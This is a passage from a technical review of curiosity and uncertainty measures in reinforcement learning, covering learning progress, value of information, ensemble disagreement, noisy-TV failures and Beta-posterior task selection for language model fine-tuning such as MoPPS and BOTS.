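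This supports information gain over plain uncertainty as a description of human curiosity, but the question favored that result because it asked participants to rate their curiosity about the bandit, not about the mine. Uncertainty about the bandit explained 16% and 27% of the variance. In this design, that uncertainty equals the expected information gain about the bandit, because the answer removes all of the uncertainty. Participants also could not act on their curiosity.

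### Learning progress

The measures above describe what the agent knows about its success rate, while learning progress describes whether that rate is improving. If an agent attempts a task a thousand times between updates, the posterior over its success rate becomes very narrow, but its learning progress is zero because its performance has not improved.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 1991, with an agent that modeled how much future experience would improve its own predictions. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later developed systems that track actual errors over time and favor activities that promise more learning. Lopes and Montesano give a simple formula. Train one model on all the data D and another on the same data without the last k experiences. Learning progress is then

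(error of the reduced model on D) − (error of the full model on D).

If the result is near zero, the last k experiences taught the agent almost nothing.

Learning progress can be calculated by subtracting recent error from earlier error, which requires no posterior and no model of the noise. A high error could mean that the agent has more to learn or that the world is random, and the agent usually doesn't know the lowest error it could reach. Subtraction largely removes this problem because the unavoidable error is in both terms. Lopes and Montesano give the example of a robot that can map most of a building but fails near mirrors. Its error there doesn't fall, so a robot guided by learning progress would explore elsewhere. Tracking recent changes in error also helps when the agent or its environment changes over time.

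Learning progress is hard to measure because the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either one. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task and compares its last ten attempts with the ten before. Even if its ability hasn't changed, the two success rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time. For a true improvement of 10 points to be twice the standard error, the agent would need about 200 attempts in each group, and the improvement may have ended by then.

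Learning progress can also differ sharply from posterior variance. The agent in the previous section went from ten straight failures on a task to eight successes in ten after an update. That is a measured progress of 80 percentage points, and most progress rules would give the task a very high priority. Yet the variance of the agent's pooled Beta record is 0.0105, about an eighth of the variance for an untried task. The untried task has no measured progress, so an agent that follows progress needs some other reason to make its first attempts.

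*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) connects learning progress to information gain. Its agent has one network that predicts the next observation and a second that predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its last update. The reward is the log of this predicted earlier error minus the log of the current error. The agent uses the second network because a single earlier prediction can be right by luck. A better model may then have a larger error on that observation, so progress appears negative even though the agent has gained information. Hou and colleagues prove that this can happen when the comparison uses one earlier model, and that averaging over possible earlier models prevents it.

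With the average, they prove that the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain. Under an additional condition, the reward is zero only when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality only guarantees that the information gain is small when the reward is small. The gain could also be small when the reward is large. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise and averages over a prior on models, whereas the second network learns from the past errors of one model. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is hard to analyze without the noise assumption.

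Information gain is more closely related to learning progress when agents reward themselves for compressing their past experience better. Houthooft and colleagues show that if the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the improvement in compression equals the KL divergence used for information gain, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments, since the two are nearly equal when updates are small.

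### Value of information

Narrowing a wide posterior improves an agent's choice only if what the agent learns could change that choice. Ronald Howard developed this idea in 1966 as the value of information, which is the expected value of the best choice after an observation minus the value of the best choice now.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of two methods for a job that it will run many times. Method A has a known success rate of 0.6. The agent has never tried method B, so its estimate for B is 0.5, and without a test it would choose A. If it tests B once and succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.667 and the agent switches to B. If the test fails, it keeps A. The expected success rate is therefore

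½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633,

and the test is worth 0.033 successes per run. Over 100 runs, that is about three extra successes, which the agent can compare with the cost of the test.

If method A instead has a known success rate of 0.7, testing B once can't improve the agent's choice, because even a success would raise B's estimate only to 0.667. B's posterior variance is still 0.083, and the test would still yield 0.193 nats of information. A method with 50 successes in 100 attempts has a very narrow posterior, but if the alternative has a known success rate of 0.5, one more test would raise the expected number of successes per run by 0.0024.

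The knowledge gradient is a rule that always makes the measurement with the largest value of this kind. Because it looks only one measurement ahead, it misses the value of testing method B in the second case. The first test alone is worth nothing, but two tests have a 1/3 chance of both succeeding, and two successes would raise method B's estimate to 0.75 and make it the better choice. The pair is therefore worth 0.017 successes per run.

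Calculating the value of information also requires a list of possible decisions and the payoff of each. A designer choosing which skill to deploy may have this list, but an agent practicing for unknown future tasks does not. Information gain is easier to justify for that agent, since it can't yet tell which answers will matter.

### An exchange rate between learning and acting

In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li and colleagues combine information gain with the agent's goals. Their basic rule is the one from *Curiosity is Knowledge*, by the same four researchers. The coefficient β determines how much expected cost the agent will accept for one nat of information. The main addition is a method for setting β during the task.

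For each sufficiently informative query, the method divides the expected cost by the expected information gain in nats. It then sets β to a high percentile of these ratios (the 75th by default), multiplied by a constant and by the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains. The agent therefore accepts a higher expected cost per nat when information is scarce and a lower one as it resolves the question. Once little uncertainty remains, β can fall below the lowest ratio, which is the minimum that the guarantees in *Curiosity is Knowledge* require.

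The first set of experiments compares several measures. In a simulated area with 400 possible sensor locations, an agent takes eight measurements of a drifting plume and then makes a decision. In the first task, it sends a response team to the source. The second task is similar, but errors near certain places carry a larger penalty. In the third, it chooses two of six suspected leaks to repair. The agent scores each measurement by β times its information gain plus its value of information, which also lets the researchers test each term alone. The table shows the average expected loss of the best available decision over the eight measurements, where lower is better.

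| Method | Locating a source | Unequal costs | Leak repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both, scheduled β | 0.0072 | 0.0360 | 16.4 |
| Both, β = 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 14.9 |
| Value of information alone | 0.0118 | 0.0357 | 15.6 |
| Information gain alone | 0.0133 | 0.0432 | 24.5 |
| Random | 0.0245 | 0.0522 | 35.0 |

The scheduled agent clearly outperformed value of information alone only on the first task, where the prior pointed to the wrong location and the scheduled agent's average loss was 39% lower. Even there, the agent that used value of information alone had the lowest actual loss after the eighth measurement, so the schedule mainly helped by reducing loss sooner. On the other two tasks, the differences between these agents could easily be due to chance. When the designer knows the decision and the losses from getting it wrong, curiosity seems to add little unless the prior is misleading.

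The best fixed β differed across the three tasks (0.1, 0 and 5), which makes a schedule attractive. Twelve of 27 schedule settings came within 5% of the best schedule for their task, compared with three of 15 fixed values, which were the best fixed value for each task. The fixed values covered a much wider range, from 0 to 10, so the comparison somewhat favors the schedule.

The paper reports 20 runs per method, but some of its figures don't fit that number. On leak repair, the agent with β = 5 has a mean loss from missed leaks of 17 and a standard error of 17. Ten runs with one missed leak of weight 170 would give exactly these values, but no set of 20 runs could, so the paper may have less evidence than it reports.

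The second set of experiments uses a signal closer to posterior variance. In a search for active drug molecules, the information term is the total reduction in posterior variance across all 1,040 candidates. Each run started with one active molecule and allowed 50 tests to find others in as many new chemical families as possible. An agent that chose tests only for their likely new target coverage found 2.0 new families on average, and one that only reduced variance found 7.4. An agent that combined both terms, with a scheduled β, found 9.75. Information-directed sampling, which weighs the shortfall from the goal against the information gained, found fewer families than the combined agent (7.95) but more active molecules in them (21.3 compared with 15.0). In a similar search for superconductors, the combined agent had the best average score, but none of its advantages was statistically significant.

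The final experiments test what the agent should be curious about. The agent designs an energy network for a user whose preferences it can learn only by asking which of two designs is better. An agent that followed its current estimate of those preferences reached a mean final score of −1.95, and one that sought only information reached −1.83. When the agent followed its estimate and also valued information about the preferences, the score rose to 5.92. Adding information about how the network behaves didn't improve the score (5.86), because the agent was limited by its uncertainty about what the user wanted.

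## How is uncertainty measured in neural networks, and can noise fool it?

The Beta posterior is easy to compute because each task has its own record, and two numbers fully describe the agent's beliefs about its success rate on that task. An agent that meets a situation with no record has to generalize from similar ones, usually with a neural network. It is then uncertain about the network's weights, which may number in the millions. Most research on this problem involves agents that play games or control simulated robots. These agents train a network to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and they receive a curiosity bonus where this model is uncertain.

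Bayes' rule defines a posterior over the weights just as it does over a success rate, but calculating it requires adding up how well every possible setting of the weights predicts the data. Houthooft and colleagues explain that this sum, an integral over all the weights, is generally intractable for networks expressive enough to model a complex environment. Checking a grid of values is also infeasible, since ten values for each of only 100 weights give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Practical systems therefore use an approximation that takes less computation, and its accuracy limits the quality of the curiosity bonus.

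### Variational posteriors

The VIME method of Houthooft and colleagues gives every weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximize

(expected log probability of the data) − KL(approximation ‖ prior),

which brings the approximation as close to the true posterior as independent normal distributions allow. The extra reward after each step is the Bayesian surprise described earlier, computed from this approximate belief. It equals η × KL(new belief ‖ old belief), where the designer chooses η.

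With independent weights, the divergence is a simple sum. A weight whose mean moves from μ₀ to μ₁ and whose standard deviation changes from σ₀ to σ₁ contributes

½[(σ₁/σ₀)² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²/σ₀² − 1] + ln(σ₀/σ₁).

If a weight's standard deviation stays at 1 and its mean moves by 0.1, the contribution is 0.005 nats. If the standard deviation stays at 0.1, the same move contributes 0.5 nats, because the agent had been much surer of that weight.

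VIME divides each divergence by a typical value from recent episodes, so the bonus reflects whether an observation is more informative than usual. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the divergences stop varying once the model has learned everything. But the typical value shrinks along with the divergences, so small differences could still affect the bonus. VIME also treats the weights as independent, which ignores correlations between them and tends to make the approximate posterior narrower than the true one.

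In 2016, Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on tasks with very rare rewards, such as one that gives a reward only when a simulated cheetah has run more than five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and VIME did significantly better.

### Ensembles and the two parts of variance

Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed a simpler substitute in 2019. They trained several networks on the same prediction task and rewarded the agent where the predictions varied most. The networks start from different random weights, and training brings their predictions together only where data are plentiful. They act as a few samples from the posterior, so their disagreement is an estimate of posterior variance.

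Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines disagreement with planning. The agent learns a compressed model of its environment, imagines short sequences of actions in it, and learns to choose actions that lead to states where the ensemble disagrees. VIME can't plan this way directly because its reward is available only after the agent has seen the next state, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

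If each network predicts both a mean and a variance, the total variance of the ensemble's prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means.

The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, the noise that the networks expect. The variance of the means is the epistemic part. Suppose three networks predict where a robot will stop, in centimeters:

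| Situation | Means | Variance in each network | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unfamiliar, firm floor | 2, 5, 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| familiar, slippery floor | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 7 | 7 | 0.007 | 7.007 |
| unfamiliar, shared mistake | 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epistemic value of 6 in the top row is the average of (−3)², 0² and 3². The firm and slippery floors have almost the same total variance, so a bonus based on total variance would be almost the same for both. A bonus based on disagreement would be 900 times larger for the unfamiliar firm floor than for the slippery one.

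In a matching result, Caron and colleagues show that the expected information gain from the next observation equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For an ensemble, this difference measures disagreement among the members. The original disagreement bonus and Plan2Explore use only the variance of the members' mean predictions, so they do not account for how noisy the next observation will be.

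Uncertainty can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts in more than one way. Suppose one network predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability and another predicts −3 or +3 with equal probability. Both means are 0, so the formula above gives an aleatoric variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of 0. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that compares the networks' low outcomes with each other and their high outcomes with each other. This method gives an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 1, because it counts disagreement about the amount of noise as epistemic uncertainty.

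### Novelty without a posterior

Some widely used bonuses estimate how new a situation is without using a posterior. The count bonuses described earlier measure this exactly, but they require a table with an entry for each situation. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walker whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten bins would require 10²⁶ entries.

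Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts in 2016 to avoid the table. A density model estimates the probability of an observation before and after training on it once. If these probabilities are ρ and ρ′, the pseudo-count is

ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

An observation counts as having occurred about twice if its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, and about 20 times if it rises only to 0.021. The agent uses this number in an ordinary count bonus. Evidence about one observation also counts toward similar ones, as it does for related tasks under a Gaussian process, but the method does not model the effects of the agent's actions.

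Random network distillation (RND), published by Yuri Burda and colleagues in 2018, uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for observations like those it has trained on and usually larger for new ones, so RND behaves like a soft visit count. The target is a fixed function of the observation, so the agent doesn't have to predict a random next state.

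### Why prediction error falls for the noisy TV

The oldest bonus of this kind, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is the model's own prediction error. On average,

squared error = noise variance + (predicted mean − true mean)².

Learning reduces only the second term. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes a test in which half the cells of a grid each show 200 black or white pixels, redrawn at random on every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives a total squared error of 50 no matter how often the agent looks. But the posterior variance for each pixel's chance of being white shrinks with repeated visits, as in the Beta model. An agent that seeks high prediction error therefore stays at the random cells, while one that seeks high posterior variance leaves, provided its posterior is correct.

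The problem also occurs without an artificial television. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player leaves a maze. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept entering and leaving mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' locations or the explosions.

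Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus fades to zero as data accumulate. They assume that the next state equals an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise with constant variance, and that the prior doesn't rule out the true function. Once the bonus has faded, the agent's estimates of long-term reward match those for the original task, so curiosity doesn't permanently distort its behavior.

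How fast the bonus shrinks depends on the problem. With a suitable Gaussian-process prior, it shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and α the smoothness of the function. For α = 2, halving the bonus takes about 8 times as much data with two dimensions and about 4,000 times as much with twenty. The guarantee applies to an exact posterior, not to the ensembles that most large systems use.

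### How the substitutes fail

Noise can cause trouble when it varies between situations. If it is the same everywhere, it adds the same amount of uncertainty to every prediction, so even total uncertainty ranks situations reasonably well. Caron and colleagues tested an ensemble on a small regression problem with more noise in the middle region. Total predictive entropy rose there despite plentiful data, but the estimated information gain stayed low.

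Disagreement alone isn't enough either, because the same amount of disagreement is harder to resolve where outcomes are noisier, as with the erratic grader in the previous section. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues divide the epistemic estimate by the aleatoric one and use the logarithm as an information-gain score. They apply it to experience replay, in which an agent stores past events and trains on them again. Many agents replay the events with the largest errors, so random events can dominate training much as a noisy TV dominates exploration. On 57 Atari games, replay based on the new score significantly outperformed error-based replay, including a version that also used an ensemble. This supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty when choosing which events to replay, but the test doesn't measure exploration.

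An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. In the bottom row of the robot table, all three networks predict 5 cm, so the disagreement is zero even if the robot stops at 9 cm. This can happen because the networks usually share a design and much of their training data. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add the squared distance between the ensemble's prediction and its training target, which would be 16 here. The correction depends on the quality of the target. In their setting, the target is the reward just received plus the agent's own estimate of later rewards, so it can be both noisy and wrong.

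The opposite failure is lasting disagreement about noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Mario and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents using ensembles and agents using RND both got trapped, although ensembles had resisted a noisy TV in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Random pixels hurt ensembles even more than photographs did. The researchers suggest that the uncertainty estimates fail when the trap contains many new states. Each random image is a new input for the next prediction, and networks that have never seen it may well disagree about what follows. RND has a similar weakness, since each image is new to the network trained to reproduce the random output.

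### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy, the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), needs only one network with two outputs, a predicted next observation and a predicted variance. The bonus is

squared prediction error − λ × predicted variance,

where λ controls the size of the correction. If the variance estimate is accurate, λ = 1 leaves the reducible part of the error. AMA kept exploring in MiniGrid and in both video games when the TV was present.

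This method needs enough data and suitable settings, however. In one MiniGrid comparison, with a setting that made the network more likely to predict noise, the agent found 100 new states without the noisy TV and 92 with it. When that setting was ten times higher, it found 85 without the TV and 5 with it. Variance estimates are also least reliable far from the training data, which is where a curious agent is meant to explore.

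Hou and colleagues tested how long the separation takes using Noisy MNIST, where an image of a 0 always leads to the same image and an image of a 1 leads to a random image of another digit. AMA's rewards for the two transitions differed until both reached zero after about 400 training steps. Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), rewards the drop from expected past error to current error. It gave both transitions similar rewards from the start, and these reached zero after about 150 steps. A method that rewards distance from remembered states kept rewarding the random digits throughout.

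Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain after learning. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's prediction. They start from the total improvement in the model's predictions over everything the agent has seen, and show that, when future improvements count as much as present ones, this total reduces to

Σ (error on first seeing a transition − error on it at the end of training).

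The final error isn't available in advance, so the critic learns from the error just after each training update. On a learnable cell, this error starts far above its final value, and the critic's estimate falls as the model improves. In practice, the bonus is therefore closer to learning progress than the derivation suggests.

Their test uses the grid with random pixels in one half. Each cell in the other half always shows the same image, which the model can learn. The table shows the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

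| Exploration signal | Final error |
| --- | --- |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| RND on grid position | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The critic's noise estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true level by step 400, about 1% of the way through training. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent that moved at random and 95% for one that was told the true noise level.

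RND performed about as well as random moves, perhaps slightly better, when given the grid position, but almost as badly as prediction error when given the pixels. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang say that counts spread visits without regard to what the agent can learn, but random moves do the same and ended with less than half the error. The noise can't have attracted the agent directly, because the count depends only on the position, not on the pixels.

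The test didn't include ensembles, and its grid has no obstacles, which makes random moves unusually effective. It shows that subtracting a learned noise level can work in a small world, but Bhaskara and Wang haven't tested the method with complex observations.

### Ensembles compared with learning progress

Hou and colleagues included an ensemble in a test based on MountainCar, in which an agent drives a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, one of the agent's actions freezes the car and returns random numbers. Each result is an average of five runs.

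| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, the ensemble was clearly better than LPM. With noise, LPM had the highest average, but its results varied so much between runs that its six-point lead could easily be due to chance. LPM lost much less coverage when the noise was added, however. The prediction-error agent used features meant to capture only what it can affect, but these failed because the agent's own actions triggered the noise. AMA, which was designed to resist this kind of noise, lost 60% of its coverage.

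In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, Hou and colleagues averaged ten runs under each condition. LPM visited the most states in both noisy conditions, with 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still triggered random images. Without noise, a method that rewards states far from those already visited came first with 1,276, only slightly ahead of the roughly 1,269 implied by LPM's overall average.

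The Atari results were also mixed, with LPM leading in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, a rival bonus based on the distance between states was best on the original game but scored nothing once the agent could trigger random images, while LPM lost only 3.9% of its score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, LPM made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

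### Counting the same uncertainty once

Even with an accurate ensemble, an agent can waste effort if it adds up the ensemble's disagreement over several steps. Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so an agent planning a route can collect the full bonus repeatedly for the same gap in its knowledge, even though the first visit might close that gap.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with a bonus they call Conditional Information Gain. For each step of an imagined route, the bonus is

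ln(disagreement + noise − disagreement already explained by earlier steps).

The ensemble's predictions show which gaps in the agent's knowledge overlap. On the unfamiliar firm floor, the three networks' predictions differ from their average by −3, 0 and 3, which gives a variance of 6. With a noise variance of 1, the first step earns ln(6 + 1) = 1.95. If the networks differ in the same way at the second step, the agent expects the first observation to remove most of its uncertainty about the second. The first observation explains 6²/7 = 5.14 of the second step's total variance of 7, so the second step earns ln(7 − 5.14) = 0.62. If the networks differ by the same amount but in an unrelated pattern, the second step earns the full 1.95. Plan2Explore would reward both steps equally in either case.

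A small ensemble creates another difficulty. If the posterior consists of five networks, the agent can only learn which of them is right, and a single observation with many dimensions may be enough to settle that. Later steps would then bring almost no reward. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by adding up the disagreement across all dimensions of a prediction and comparing only these sums between steps. The result is no longer a strict bound on information gain, but without this change, an agent in a maze soon stopped reaching new areas.

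The bonus was tested on twelve tasks with five runs each, and curiosity was the agents' only reward. Six were MiniGrid tasks, in which the agent has to pass through rooms, find keys or clear obstacles. Three of these were ordinary, and three had a distractor whose random output depended on the agent's actions. The other six tasks involved simulated robots, and two of these tasks had a distractor. All methods used the same underlying system, and Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore used the same ensemble.

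On the noisy MiniGrid tasks, only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore kept succeeding at a useful rate. RND, prediction error and three other methods dropped to nearly zero successes. Conditional Information Gain succeeded more often than Plan2Explore on every noisy task, and about ten times as often on the ordinary version of the task with many rooms. Since both methods used the same ensemble, the gain came from the bonus formula. In a separate robot maze test, discounting repeated uncertainty accounted for most of the gain in learning speed, while the noise term had no clear effect of its own.

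Joseph and colleagues go too far in describing ensemble methods as immune to the distractor by construction. Such methods failed in Mario and Space Invaders, and Plan2Explore also lost coverage in Joseph and colleagues' own noisy robot maze. Their formula uses a single noise level for all states, so it can't lower the bonus where noise is unusually high.

Older methods did better in some of the comparisons. On the ordinary obstacle task, APT, a 2021 method that rewards visiting a wide range of states, had about twice as many successes as Conditional Information Gain, but it failed when noise was present. In a robot task with few possible configurations, Plan2Explore and RND reached full coverage sooner. On a noisy button puzzle, RND and Plan2Explore kept most of their coverage, and the best result came from multiplying Plan2Explore's bonus by a bonus for novelty within the current episode.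 That combination generally did worse than Plan2Explore alone, and Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for why it did best on this puzzle.

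## Does posterior uncertainty help train language models?

Choosing practice tasks by their estimated success rate can speed up language model training. The benefit seems to come mainly from the estimates, and there is much less evidence that the uncertainty around them helps. Most of the systems tested so far use methods related to the posterior-variance signal, usually Thompson sampling.

### Why attempts go to waste

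Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each task several times, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. An update then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

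advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If the true success rate is p, a group of k attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 16 attempts, this probability is almost 100% when p is 0.5, 81% when p is 0.1 and 15% when p is 0.01.

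Avoiding wasted groups doesn't require a target as strict as 0.5, since a success rate of 0.1 usually gives a mixed group too. Another reason to target 0.5 is that it gives larger updates. In a group where a share p of the attempts succeeds, the average absolute advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.1.

A selector that favors tasks with a success rate near 0.5 favors the same random outcomes that a curious agent should learn to ignore. This makes sense for GRPO, which needs both successes and failures to compare. But if a broken verifier passed half of all attempts at random, the task would look ideal, and more attempts would only bring the estimated success rate closer to 0.5.

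The direct way to avoid wasted groups is to attempt more tasks than needed and discard those whose attempts all get the same result. Dynamic Sampling, part of a 2025 training system called DAPO, does this. But generating the attempts takes most of the compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict beforehand which tasks will be useful.

### Value disagreement

In 2020, Yunzhi Zhang, Pieter Abbeel and Lerrel Pinto proposed choosing practice goals by value disagreement. Their agents learned robot and navigation tasks in simulation. Each agent trained several value functions, which estimate how well it will do on a given goal, and practiced more often on goals where the estimates differed. The estimates should all be high for mastered goals and all be low for hopeless ones, so they are more likely to differ for goals that the agent has only begun to reach.

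This is a posterior-variance signal in the strict sense, with an ensemble in place of an exact posterior. It uses uncertainty to find tasks of the right difficulty, but a task can have the right difficulty even when there is little uncertainty about it. If an agent has a well-established success rate of 0.5 on a goal, the value functions will agree and the goal will get low priority, although the agent could learn a lot from it with GRPO. The selectors for language models therefore set the desired difficulty separately and use the posterior to estimate which tasks have it.

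### MoPPS

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, introduce Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS). (They are a different group from Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, who analyzed Thompson sampling.) MoPPS keeps a Beta posterior for each task, starting from Beta(1, 1). Before each update, it takes a random set of candidate tasks and draws one success rate from each posterior. It selects the tasks whose draws are closest to 0.5, 256 of them in the mathematics experiments. The model attempts each selected task eight times and trains on the results. MoPPS then updates the two parameters of each selected task:

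α ← λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + successes

β ← λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + failures

Here α₀ and β₀ are the parameters of the prior, and λ is the share of the old evidence that MoPPS keeps. Suppose a task has a Beta(5, 5) posterior and the model now succeeds in all eight attempts. With λ = 0.5, the new posterior is Beta(11, 3), with a mean of 0.79. Without discounting, it would be Beta(13, 5), with a mean of 0.72. Discounting lets the estimate follow the model's changing abilities better than an ordinary Beta record does.

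MoPPS updates the posteriors only for the tasks it has just selected, so a task it drops for being too hard keeps its narrow posterior even if the model later becomes able to solve it.

The table shows accuracy after training, in percent. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks. In the number puzzles, the model must reach a target using given numbers and basic arithmetic. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

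| Model and tasks | Random selection | MoPPS | Dynamic Sampling | Attempts used by Dynamic Sampling, relative to MoPPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 48.6 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 4.0 |
| 7B, mathematics | 59.3 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 4.0 |
| 3B, number puzzles | 69.9 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 4.6 |
| 7B, number puzzles | 77.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 4.1 |
| 3B, geometry | 40.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 2.6 |
| 7B, geometry | 46.2 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 2.4 |

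MoPPS beat random selection in all six comparisons with the same number of attempts and roughly matched Dynamic Sampling with far fewer attempts. Part of the gain in mathematics may come from a weak baseline, because performance collapsed during training with random selection. Each accuracy is an average over 16 answers per problem, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

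The posteriors did track difficulty. The rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates rose during training and settled above 0.5. Qu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of the posterior mean, but it is too loose to be useful. When applied repeatedly with any λ below 1, the bound settles at 0.5 or more, even if the model never changes and there is no sampling error. Always guessing a success rate of 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

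In the number puzzles, a target of 0.5 worked better than 0.3 or 0.7, and keeping all old evidence significantly reduced performance. Keeping none made the estimates unstable. A version of the method that measured every task's difficulty before training and never updated the estimates started well but fell behind as the model changed.

MoPPS also helped with PPO, an older training method that does not compare attempts within a group. With one attempt per task, accuracy on the number puzzles rose from 62.3% to 69.1%, so intermediate difficulty does more than avoid zero advantages. In that test, Qu and colleagues counted each result eight times to strengthen the signal, so a first success gave Beta(9, 1) instead of Beta(2, 1), with about a seventh of the variance. The gain evidently didn't depend on an accurate measure of uncertainty.

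### Discounting and borrowed evidence in BOTS

MoPPS has little data to work with when the task collection is large, because most tasks have no results yet. *BOTS* (Bayesian Online Task Selection; Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding predicted results for tasks that the model did not attempt in the latest round. It also keeps a Beta posterior for each task and selects the tasks whose random draws from that posterior are closest to 0.5.

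BOTS bases its predictions on two reference models, one weaker and one stronger, whose success rates on every task are already known. Suppose that on the latest batch the weaker model averages a success rate of 0.3, the stronger one averages 0.7, and the model in training averages 0.4, a quarter of the way from the weaker to the stronger. On another task, where the reference models score 0.2 and 0.8, its predicted success rate is 0.2 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.35. BOTS also smooths its estimate of the model's position between the two over time.

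Let d be the share of old evidence that BOTS discards at each step, n the number of attempts per selected task, and ρ the weight of a predicted result. If q is the predicted success rate, the updates for the success parameter are:

- just attempted: α ← (1 − d)α + dα₀ + successes
- not attempted: α ← (1 − d)α + dα₀ + ρnq

The failure parameter β follows the same rule, with failures in place of successes and 1 − q in place of q.

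The sum N = α + β is the effective sample size, which determines how narrow the posterior is for a given mean. Each step multiplies the old N by 1 − d and adds dN₀ from the prior, plus n for a task the model has attempted or ρn for one it hasn't. If a task always receives the same treatment, N stops changing when the discarded and added amounts are equal:

- attempted at every step: N = N₀ + n/d
- never attempted: N = N₀ + ρn/d

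The recommended settings are d = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. With 16 attempts and a uniform prior, for which N₀ = 2, the first limit is 2 + 16/0.1 = 162 and the second is 2 + 1.6/0.1 = 18. At a mean of 0.5, these limits give posterior standard deviations of 0.039 and 0.115. If the model stops attempting a task whose effective sample size has reached 162, that size falls to about 68 after ten steps and keeps falling towards 18. Neglected tasks therefore become uncertain again, which does not happen in MoPPS.

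Few tasks could approach 162 in the main mathematics experiment. The 1.5B model trained for 100 steps with 256 tasks per step, for a total of 25,600 selections from about 54,400 tasks. More than half the tasks were never attempted, so their posteriors depended entirely on the prior and the predictions.

The predictions can also make a neglected task look well understood. If both reference models always fail a task, the predicted success rate stays at zero even if the model in training improves. The posterior then approaches Beta(1, 17), which has a variance of 0.0028. At each step, a draw from this distribution has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of landing within 0.05 of the target. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction stops depending on the current model when both reference models have the same success rate.

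### Aiming for a target is different from seeking thin evidence

In MoPPS and BOTS, a wide posterior alone does not raise a task's priority. The table lists the five records from the earlier sections in descending order of posterior variance and gives the chance that a draw falls within 0.05 of the 0.5 target.

| Record | Chance of a draw between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| --- | --- |
| untried | 10% |
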